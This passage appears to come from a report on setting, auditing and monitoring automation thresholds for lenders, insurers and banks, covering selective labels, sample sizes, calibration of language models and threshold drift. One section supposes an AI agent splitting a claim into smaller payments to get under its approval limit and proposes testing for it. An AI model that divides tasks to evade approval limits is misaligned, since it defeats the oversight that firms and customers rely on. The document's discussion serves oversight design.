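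A firm can also save by recovering the most informative outcomes first. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) hid the repayment records of some past loans and then revealed part of them. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, chosen for how much they could change the estimate of the worst losses, removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% for a random choice. This method doesn't work for declined applications, because they have no outcomes to recover. A firm also can't use the plain average of a targeted sample as its error rate, because it deliberately chose unusual cases.

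### Approving some refusals at random

A lender can create the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Because they are chosen at random, their default rate is a fair estimate for everyone refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such a sample from a microlender, which very few earlier studies had. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains that such a sample is expensive because it includes high-risk applicants.

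The expense depends mostly on the size of the loans. Suppose a lender makes loans of $2,000 to 500 randomly chosen refused applicants, earning $200 on each repaid loan and losing $1,200 on each default. If 100 of them default, the lender loses $40,000 overall and learns that the default rate among refused applicants is probably between 17% and 24%. With the mortgages above, the same number of defaults would produce an overall loss of $5.6 million.

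A lender can learn more for the same money by approving, say, one in ten of the applicants just below the cut-off and one in 200 of those further below. It then counts each person approved from the first group as ten people and each from the second as 200. Smaller loans also limit the loss, but someone who repays $500 might still default on $10,000.

Random approvals also harm the borrowers who default. In the example, 100 people end up with a debt they can't repay and a damaged credit record, partly because a lender wanted data. Lending rules may also forbid a loan that the lender expects to be unaffordable. But 400 people get a loan they would have been refused, and later applicants benefit if the lender finds that its cut-off was too strict. Random approvals seem defensible for small loans to people near the cut-off. The lender should exclude anyone it has specific reason to think can't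 afford the repayments, even though it will then learn nothing about them.

The method works poorly in some of the other workflows. Paying a refused claim doesn't reveal whether it was valid, so an insurer learns more by investigating it. An employer can interview a few rejected applicants with little risk to the applicants. But a bank that released payments at random when it suspected they were fraudulent could cost a customer her savings. It can hold those payments and phone the customers instead.

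### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

A firm can sometimes learn from differences in how lenient its reviewers are, without approving anyone at random. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, so the lenient judges' records include outcomes missing from the strict judges' records. In the study's simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people.

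Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate a model's error rate with a method they call contraction. For example, a lender's most lenient loan officer might approve 80 of every 100 applicants, while a stricter one approves 60, of whom five default. The lender takes the lenient officer's 80 loans and removes the 20 the model scores as riskiest. If three of the remaining 60 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

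The comparison is fair only if both officers receive similar applicants, and not if, for example, the senior officer gets the difficult files. It also provides no information about the 20 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused, and these may be the ones a new model would treat differently.

D'Amour explains a more recent method, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which uses a randomised trial of two decision processes, such as officers with and without AI advice. The method uses some outcomes from each process to estimate how well the AI would perform alone, and gives a narrower range than a comparison with either process would. A person still makes every real decision during the trial, which matters if the AI is unproven.

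### Inferring outcomes for declined applicants

Lenders have long tried to estimate how declined applicants would have repaid, a practice they call reject inference. One version, known as parcelling, groups applicants by score. If 10% of the accepted borrowers in a group defaulted, the lender might assume that 15% of the declined applicants in the same group would have done so, label that share as defaulters and retrain its model on everyone. The lender has no data that can confirm the 15% it chose.

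Many other versions assume that accepted and declined applicants with the same recorded details would repay equally often. Kozodoi and colleagues give a case where this fails, in which staff may refuse people with a court judgment for debt even though the model approves them. If the judgment isn't in the model's data, the declined applicants are riskier than their recorded details suggest. These methods also need some accepted applicants of every kind, because a bank that has never lent to anyone with a score below 500, for example, has no data on how such people repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states this condition formally.

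When Kozodoi and colleagues tested reject inference on the randomly approved loans, they found it had only modest potential to improve the scores. Using a better estimate of the model's accuracy to choose the acceptance rate raised profit by about 8%. They also found that tests on previously accepted applicants, which most earlier studies used, give misleading results.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* is more critical still, although its author helped write the 2013 study that applied one such correction to the German bank's data. It concludes that the data do not identify what the correction corrects for. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, over repeated retraining, these methods can raise a model's accuracy while its recall collapses. (Recall is the share of the cases a model should detect that it does detect.)

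Mansouri instead states the assumption and reports a range. The method limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between seen and hidden cases with the same details. If the odds differ by a factor of three at most, a crude application to the German bank as a whole puts the default rate across all applicants between 2.6% and 8.6%, a far more useful range than 1.7% to 61%. Someone has to justify the factor of three, but an outsider can at least see it and dispute it.

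### How many files are enough?

If an auditor finds no errors in n randomly chosen files, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n

Even if an auditor finds no errors in 3,000 files, the true error rate could be about 0.1%. Supporting a threshold of 0.2% takes about 1,500 files if the auditor finds no errors, about 2,370 if they find one, and about 3,150 if they find two.

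Even a good system will often fail such an audit. With a true error rate of 0.1%, half of what the threshold allows, the chance of finding no errors in 1,500 files is only 22%. The firm would have to audit nearly 10,000 files, and allow up to 12 errors, to have a four-in-five chance of passing. At $40 a file, that would cost nearly $400,000.

The highest consequence levels are the hardest to support. Because the threshold is the review cost divided by the error cost, the number of clean files needed is about three times the error cost divided by the review cost. It rises in proportion to the harm, while the number of cases usually falls. The table uses a $40 review and invented case numbers:

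| Decision | Cost of an error | Threshold | Error-free files needed | Cases a year | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for water damage | $2,000 | 2% | 149 | 20,000 | 3 days |
| Refuse a nursing stay | $20,000 | 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,000 | 18 months |
| Refuse long-term care after a severe injury | $200,000 | 0.02% | 14,978 | 60 | 250 years |

No realistic audit can show that the system is safe enough to make the last of the three kinds of decision alone, so an insurer should keep a person involved in those decisions even if it has never seen the system make a mistake. Pooling all three kinds would produce a large sample quickly, but nearly all of the sample would be water damage claims.

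An audit also estimates the average error rate for the whole group, but the threshold applies to each case. Cases that barely qualify for automatic handling are usually riskier than the rest, so they should make up a larger share of the sample.

### Choosing a threshold with a stated guarantee

Some methods use a labelled sample to choose the threshold itself. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, test one called Learn Then Test. The firm supplies scored cases with known answers, the highest error rate it will accept, and the chance it will take of choosing a threshold that exceeds that rate. The procedure has four steps:

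1. List the candidate thresholds, strictest first, before looking at the sample.
2. For each one, count the cases the system would complete and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the chance of so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the limit. Accept the threshold if this chance is small enough.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the most lenient threshold accepted. If none passes, the system completes nothing.

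Suppose an insurer accepts an error rate of 2% and a 5% chance of choosing badly:

| Score required | Cases completed | Errors | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 2% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 1.3% | Accept |
| 97% | 700 | 7 (1.0%) | 3% | Accept |
| 95% | 1,000 | 15 (1.5%) | 15% | Stop |

The insurer requires a score of 97%. At 95%, the observed error rate is also within the limit, but a system whose true error rate was right at the limit would show an error rate that low about 15% of the time.

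Messoudi and Mansar compared Learn Then Test with two simpler rules on content moderation, safety and document-ranking tasks. Trusting the model's own scores led to an error rate above the limit in 42% of the settings where they could measure it. Choosing a threshold whose observed error rate was within the limit still led to an error rate above the limit in 51.7%. Learn Then Test exceeded the limit in 7.8%.

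Conformal risk control, a related method, needs fewer cases but promises less. In the version used by *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), it selects the most lenient threshold for which:

(errors let through + 1) ÷ (sample size + 1) ≤ limit

The added error is a safety margin. With no errors in the sample, a 0.2% limit requires 499 cases instead of 1,497. However, the guarantee holds only on average across the samples a firm might have drawn, so an insurer with 499 error-free cases could still have a true error rate of 0.6%.

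Firms should also check which error rate the limit applies to. *CRC-Router* (2026), which tests the method on medical findings, limits the probability that the system both accepts a finding and gets it wrong. If an insurer's system completes 1,000 of 10,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, that probability is 1%, although 10% of the completed claims are wrong. Learn Then Test, as Messoudi and Mansar use it, limits the error rate among completed cases.

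*Beyond Aggregate Risk* sets a separate threshold and limit for each class of output, as an insurer might for payments and refusals, and pools classes that are too small. Such methods can still have too few cases in a class to work with. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a medical study, a 10% limit required at least nine patients who had the event. A calibration sample of 31 patients contained only 7.1 such patients on average, so the method often sent nearly every case to review.

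Labelling a larger sample can save more than it costs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheap AI judge that passed doubtful cases to a stronger AI, using a threshold set by a cautious statistical rule. With 96 labelled cases, the rule escalated a median of 32% of cases. With 384, it escalated 13%, and the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy fell from 5.2% to 2.9%. Without the rule's safety margin, that risk was about 45% with about 100 labels. If escalation fell as much at a firm with 100,000 cases a year and $40 reviews, the 288 extra labels would save it $760,000 a year. Claims may behave differently from the text comparisons in this study, but even a much smaller effect would cover the cost of labelling.

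Cautious error estimates also lead to extra human review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) estimated how many errors remained among patient records that nobody had yet reviewed. The actual error rate reached 5% after people had reviewed 42% of the records, but the estimate reached 5% only after they had reviewed 56%.

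### What breaks the guarantee

These guarantees apply only if the labelled sample resembles the cases the system will handle. Selective labels break this condition. A lender that calibrates on approved loans gets a guarantee only about applicants like those it approved, and an insurer that calibrates on appealed refusals gets one only about refusals like those appealed. Organisations therefore have to apply the remedies above before they calibrate.

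A less obvious mistake is to use the same data to adjust a model's confidence scores and to choose a threshold. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) used the same 1,000 decisions for both, and the accepted decisions had an error rate of 9.2% on those data and 14.0% on new data. The study also found that far less could be automated when a case contained several decisions. About two-thirds of the individual decisions passed their threshold, but only 11 of 200 cases had all five decisions pass a stricter one.

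With strict limits, these methods often find no acceptable threshold. At a 5% limit, Learn Then Test found one for only 21% of Messoudi and Mansar's model-dataset combinations. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a valid threshold for one of eight question-answering benchmarks at a 5% limit and for all eight at 30%. The 0.2% limit for refusing nursing care is 25 times stricter than 5%. Stronger models and larger samples would help, but a firm shouldn't relax the limit just to get a threshold.

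### When experts disagree

The methods described so far all assume that the label is correct. But when the outcome is hidden, the label is often an expert's opinion, as it was when physicians re-examined Medicare Advantage denials for the inspector general.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes learning from cases on which experts consistently agree. For example, if almost every underwriter would refuse an applicant, a lender could treat the refusal as correct. In simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that a similar approach worked best except where the experts shared a bias. If an insurer's handlers were all prejudiced against claims from one neighbourhood, the insurer would record their biased decisions as correct.

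When experts disagree about which decisions were wrong, the error rate depends on how many of them must agree before a decision counts as an error. Suppose three clinicians each review the same 300 refusals of care. If 12 refusals are judged wrong by all three, 24 by at least two and 54 by at least one, the error rate is 4%, 8% or 18%. Reviewing more files would make each figure more precise but wouldn't settle which one to use.

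Auditors' mistakes also limit how low an error rate they can confirm. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, a perfect system appears to have an error rate of 1%, five times the 0.2% threshold. The firm can correct for this, but only if it knows the auditors' accuracy very precisely. Suppose auditors mark 1.1% of decisions as wrong and catch 90% of real errors. The true error rate is about 0.11% if they wrongly mark 1.0% of correct decisions, and 0.22% if they wrongly mark 0.9%.

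Li and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in 240 answers that people had re-examined. By the original labels, the cheap judge made 30 errors and the stronger one made 32. By the corrected labels, they made 10 and 4. The original labels had inflated both error rates and made the stronger judge look slightly worse than the cheap one.

A firm can remove many of the auditors' mistakes by having a second expert, who hasn't seen the first opinion, check every decision marked as wrong and a sample of those marked as right. For the disagreements that remain, management has to decide what counts as an error, and can use the consequence level as a guide. An insurer might count a refusal of care as wrong if any of the three clinicians would have approved it, but a small payment as wrong only if most handlers would have refused it. The disputed cases should go to a person, whatever the model's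 confidence score. If many of them arise from the same unclear policy clause, rewriting the clause will probably prevent more errors than moving the threshold.

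## What makes a threshold fail after it has been set?

A firm that sets a threshold from a large random sample knows the threshold's error rate only at the time of the sample. Afterwards, the model, the cases and the behaviour of customers and staff can all change while the routing rule still requires a score of 98%. Most of the evidence below on scores comes from tests of language models, and most of the evidence on customers and staff concerns limits that don't involve AI.

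### How well confidence scores match accuracy

To measure calibration, a tester sorts past cases into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share that turned out right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Suppose 800 claims score 98% and the decision is right on 784 of them, so the gap is zero. Another 200 score 90%, but the decision is right on only 150, a gap of 15 points. The expected calibration error is only 3 points, but if the insurer automatically pays claims that score 90% or more, a quarter of its decisions at the cut-off are wrong.

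Calibration error can also be zero when the scores are useless. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that always states its overall accuracy has no calibration error, yet it gives right and wrong answers the same score, so no cut-off can separate them. Testers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% has a Brier score of 0.16, while one that stated 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one would score 0.

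Language models tend to overstate their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, whose stated confidence averaged 88% although they were right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of a task about predicting people's lifespans, they stated 34% confidence when the true probability of being right was about 10%. A firm that checks calibration mainly on routine files could easily miss overconfidence on difficult ones, so it should also check those separately.

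ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. The two best models had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five did worse than someone who guessed at random and always stated 25%, which would give 0.1875. The worst, at 0.367, was one of Google's newest models in the test. Both studies used puzzles and general questions, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so the figures don't transfer to claims or loans.

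Some small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether or not they are right, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). With such a model, raising the required score from 90% to 95% may change almost nothing.

The usual remedy is to recalibrate the scores on the firm's own cases. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists several methods. The simplest, histogram binning, replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its group, so the 90% scores in the claims example above would become 75%. It can't help when every case has the same score. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal states contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence does, and used it to improve calibration by a factor of four to seven. That requires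 access to the model's internal workings, which a firm that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

### Do language models escalate at the right point?

An AI agent may also decide for itself when to ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on four main tasks: predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had rated a comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model received a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. It made a prediction, then chose to act on it or escalate.

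DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy given in the hint to estimate the point at which each model escalated half its cases. This threshold ranged from 53% accuracy for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which means that those two would probably escalate most cases even if the hint were always right. The threshold didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. It was higher for the larger Qwen3.5 model (81%) than for the smaller one (56%), but lower for GPT-5-mini than for the smaller GPT-5-nano (91%). None of these thresholds was wrong in itself, because the models weren't given the costs of errors and reviews. But if a firm lets the model decide when to escalate, the threshold will depend on which model it uses.

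The models also overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on comments.

An overconfident model in effect lowers the threshold by the size of its bias. Suppose a check costs $40 and an error costs $2,000, which justifies a threshold of 98%, and the model overstates its accuracy by 9 points. It will then complete claims on which its true accuracy is 89%, and the insurer will lose an average of $220 per claim to avoid a $40 check.

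The researchers then told two models that an error costs four times as much as a review, so they should escalate below 75% accuracy. The table shows how often they made the right choice:

| Model | No help | Told the costs | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation did better still. The trained model chose correctly in almost every case, including on the film task, which the training had left out. However, it got its accuracy figure from the hint. The training had taught it the arithmetic but not how accurate it was, so without a hint it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

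A firm can do this arithmetic in ordinary software outside the model, using error rates it has measured for each class of decision. That seems safer than relying on the model's judgement. The study covers only yes-or-no decisions, and its loan task measured agreement with the lender's past choices, not whether borrowers repaid.

### When the cases or the model change

The bank in the first section had 100 frauds among 100,000 payments. Its model catches 90% of frauds, so it missed 10. If fraud doubles to 200 payments, the model still catches 90% at the same cut-off but misses 20.

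Meanwhile, the share of the bank's alerts that turn out to be fraud rises from 8% (90 of 1,089) to 15% (180 of 1,178), so a team that tracks only this share will see an improvement while customers lose twice as much. The scores are also now too low. If the new frauds resemble the old ones, a payment that scores 1% now has about a 2% chance of being fraudulent. A bank that wants to check every payment with more than a 2% chance of fraud has to set its cut-off at 1% on the existing scores or recalibrate them.

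Base rates move like this in practice, though less sharply. In the dataset used by *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the fraud rate fell from 4.32% to 3.13% over three periods and then rose to 3.75%. The study found no sign that the link between case features and fraud had changed, and no significant drop in the model's performance. A firm that monitored only performance could have missed the change in the fraud rate.

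A threshold can also fail because people's behaviour changes. When many cash businesses closed in spring 2020, American banks saw more customers split cash deposits to stay under $10,000, according to *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024). The paper suggests that criminals had been mixing their money with those businesses' takings and had to find another way to deposit it. A model trained on 2019 data would have had few examples of them splitting deposits.

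*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares leaving a loan model alone, recalibrating it every period, retraining it every period, and acting only when monitoring detects a problem. It assigns each retraining a cost of five units, so retraining in all nine periods costs 45 and leaving the model alone costs zero. Recalibration corrects the probabilities but keeps the ranking of applicants, so it can handle a recession that makes everyone riskier but not one that makes restaurant owners riskier and leaves civil servants unaffected.

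A supplier can cause the same problem overnight by upgrading the model. Since newer models are sometimes worse calibrated, a firm should keep a set of cases with known answers and run every new version on it before switching to it.

A firm can detect slower changes with control charts, which factories have long used to detect faulty production. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) adapts them to probability forecasts. One chart signals when events become more common than predicted, another when they become rarer, and two more when the forecasts are too extreme or too moderate. The charts can give a warning only once outcomes are known, which happens much sooner for payment fraud than for loans.

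### Customers who stay below the line

FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* defines structuring as breaking up transactions to evade reporting rules. In one case FinCEN describes, a customer learned from a bank teller that cash deposits of $10,000 or more required a form. He then deposited more than $540,000 at several banks in amounts between $9,000 and $9,900. The banks reported him, and a jury convicted him of nearly 60 felony charges.

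Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, measured trading just below the limit for identity checks on cryptocurrency exchanges in the summer of 2020, when some countries required checks for trades of 1,000 dollars or euros and above. Most of the currency groups examined had two to eight times as many trades just below the limit as expected. Exchanges that checked everyone showed no such excess. The data can't distinguish money launderers from customers who simply didn't want to hand over a passport, but customers clearly responded to the limit.

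Keeping the limit secret may help. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for transactions split to stay below the confidential alert limits of Spar Nord, a Danish bank where Jensen worked. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of transactions of each size, leaving out sizes near the limit, then checked for more transactions than the curve predicted just below the limit and fewer just above it. They found no sign of splitting among about 300,000 transactions of two types. In simulations, the test always detected splitting that involved 0.5% of transactions but sometimes missed it at 0.1%, so a few well-informed criminals could still have escaped notice.

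Any bank can run this test on its own data. It can also add up each customer's transactions over a week or a month and check a small random sample of transactions below the limit. Insurers need these measures more than banks do, because a customer who receives an automatic payment within seconds can guess where the limit is.

### Staff who work to the limit

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 loan applications at a European bank where software made the accept-or-reject decision. Loan officers couldn't overrule it, but they could change the data and ask for a new rating. Their bonuses depended on how much they lent, not on whether borrowers repaid.

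In one application, the customer's rating was one step too poor for a loan. The loan officer raised the customer's recorded monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 and cut the recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000, and the rating passed. She then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the rating fail again, put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The bank's main records kept only the final version.

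Loan officers made more attempts to rate an application when it first fell below the cut-off. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off but left sales targets unchanged, and the extra attempts moved to the new line. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a 10–15% higher default rate, so the changes were probably, in many cases, not honest corrections. The journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), again concludes that officers with volume bonuses manipulated the ratings.

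A threshold on a language model's score could fail if staff can upload a different photograph or reword a summary until the score passes. A firm should record every attempt and examine files that passed after several quick changes.

There is much less evidence on claims staff who value claims just below their authority limit. The nearest documented habit is "stair-stepping", in which a handler raises the money set aside for a claim in many small steps. CLM, an association for claims professionals, attributes it to causes such as poor planning and lack of expertise. PropertyCasualty360's *Claims Adjusters Should Keep Off the Stairs* (2011) attributes it to raising the sum without considering the claim's final value. Neither source describes it as a way to avoid an authority limit.

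Claims handlers have an incentive to value claims just below their authority limit. *Adjuster Authority in Insurance Claims*, a post on the pro-policyholder law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law, says small payments often go through quickly while larger ones stall at the adjuster's limit. WorkCompCentral, a trade publication, describes $10,000 limits as so low that adjusters spend much of their time seeking permission. If the limit is $5,000, for example, a handler who values a $5,300 claim at $4,950 avoids having to seek permission, and the customer loses $350.

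An insurer can look for this with the Danish test. Suppose a team with a $5,000 limit values 40 claims between $4,000 and $4,500 and 36 between $5,500 and $6,000. A smooth curve would put about 38 claims in each of the two bands between these, $4,500 to $5,000 and $5,000 to $5,500. If the insurer finds 61 in the lower band and 15 in the upper, someone who doesn't know the limit should revalue a sample of the 61.

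### AI agents that divide a task

An AI agent could get past a limit by dividing a task into steps that are each approved. For example, if the limit applies to each payment rather than the whole claim, an agent could settle an $1,800 claim in two payments of $900. This can happen without any intent to evade the limit, since the agent may use smaller steps only because they go through.

None of the studies described here records an agent splitting a task to stay under its limit in claims, underwriting, hiring or transaction monitoring. This is only weakly reassuring, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave their models single decisions, which could not be split, and few firms in the British survey let agents approve customer outcomes. A firm can test its own agent by giving it 100 dummy tasks slightly above its limit and counting how many it escalates, refuses or splits.

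### Pressure to loosen

Loosening a threshold produces a visible saving immediately, while the errors appear later and often in someone else's budget. Suppose an insurer lowers its required score from 98% to 95%, which removes 3,000 claim checks a month at $40 each. The claims department saves $120,000 a month. If 3.5% of the unchecked claims are wrong and each error costs $2,000, the insurer loses $210,000 a month, but the loss goes unnoticed because nobody reviews those files.

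FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes this process at U.S. Bank, whose alert caps were discussed earlier. In 2009 the officer in charge of its anti-money-laundering work warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and forecast a 47% rise in alerts. In 2012 the bank still had only 30 investigators, and that year it stopped the tests that showed what it was missing because of the caps. The chief compliance officer later removed the caps from a list of weaknesses prepared for the chief executive.

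When the bank reviewed part of the period, it filed 1,528 late reports because of the suppressed alerts. FinCEN also penalised the responsible executive. The case involved ordinary monitoring software, but a bank could cap an AI system's alerts just as easily.

The employee who managed U.S. Bank's monitoring system also validated it. The Justice Department later sought an order requiring the bank to report yearly on its independent testing, including reviews of how it generates alerts.

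### A procedure for changing thresholds

The following procedure is a suggestion with invented figures, for an insurer that pays water-damage claims automatically at a score of 98%.

1. Approval: the claims department may propose a looser threshold but not approve it. The named manager who answers for these claims has to sign, together with someone from the risk department whose bonus doesn't depend on claims costs. From level 3 of the authority table upwards, a senior executive signs too. Any of them may tighten the threshold immediately.
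2. Evidence: the department submits a random sample of files from between the old and new lines, because the change affects only these. To move from 98% to 97%, it has to show that fewer than 2% of the claims in that band are wrong. At most three errors in 400 files would be enough, with 95% confidence. A backlog is not evidence. Management may decide to accept more errors in order to clear one, but it has to record the expected cost and a date on which the old threshold returns.
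3. Trial: the system uses the new line for a random fifth of eligible claims for three months, and auditors compare them with the rest. The insurer decides in advance which result would end the trial. A lender would need a longer trial, with a year or more of repayments.
4. Automatic tightening: the system returns to the last stricter threshold if someone changes the model, its tools or its instructions without a new test, if audits signal a higher error rate, if confirmed fraud rises by half, or if claims pile up just below a limit. It also does so if an audit is overdue, since otherwise managers could avoid bad results by stopping the tests, as U.S. Bank did. Only people can loosen the threshold again.

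Tightening a threshold here means sending more cases to a person, not having the system refuse more of them. If a bank's system blocked payments at every warning, honest customers would have their payments blocked too. The firm also needs spare reviewers for the extra cases.

Triggers need some tolerance for chance. Suppose auditors check 200 files a week and the true error rate is 1%, so they expect two errors a week. An alarm set at five errors will go off by chance in about 5% of weeks, or nearly three times a year. If the error rate doubles, that alarm takes about three weeks on average to go off. An alarm set at seven errors goes off by chance only about once in four years, but takes about nine weeks on average to go off after the same doubling. A nine-week delay may be acceptable for small payments, but for refusals of care I would use the lower threshold and accept the false alarms.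 Some control charts do better than either rule by adding up the evidence from week to week.

### How often should a threshold move?

Every change to a threshold means that two people with the same case may be treated differently. This matters little if the threshold only determines whether a handler checks a payment, because both customers should receive the same amount, but it matters far more if the threshold decides the outcome. At the European bank in the loan-officer study, software automatically rejected applicants in January 2009 who could have had a loan with the same rating in December. The bank tightened the threshold because it expected the economy to worsen, but if it had changed the threshold every week, an applicant's result would have depended heavily on the day she applied.

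Changing a threshold frequently also leaves too little evidence to judge each setting. The insurer in the earlier example needed 18 months of nursing refusals to support a single threshold. If it changed the threshold every month, it would never know how well any of them worked. It could also mistake luck for improvement. Suppose a manager tries ten settings, each with a true error rate of 2%, and audits 150 files for each. There is about a 40% chance that at least one setting will show no errors, and she may adopt it in the mistaken belief that it works better than the others.

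Leaving everything fixed also treats customers unequally. After fraud doubled in the earlier example, the old cut-off released payments with twice the risk it had allowed before. A firm can avoid much of this conflict by recalibrating its scores often and changing its policy rarely. The bank keeps its rule of checking every payment with more than a 2% chance of fraud, and updates the scores so that payments scored at 2% turn out to be fraudulent about 2% of the time. Payments with the same risk then receive the same treatment in March and in September, although an honest customer may face a check in September because other people committed more fraud over the summer.

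The insurer could review the policy twice a year and tighten it between reviews if the need is urgent. New thresholds should normally apply only to new cases. But if an audit finds that the old threshold let through wrongful refusals, the insurer should reopen those cases, because the patients may not know they were wrongly refused.
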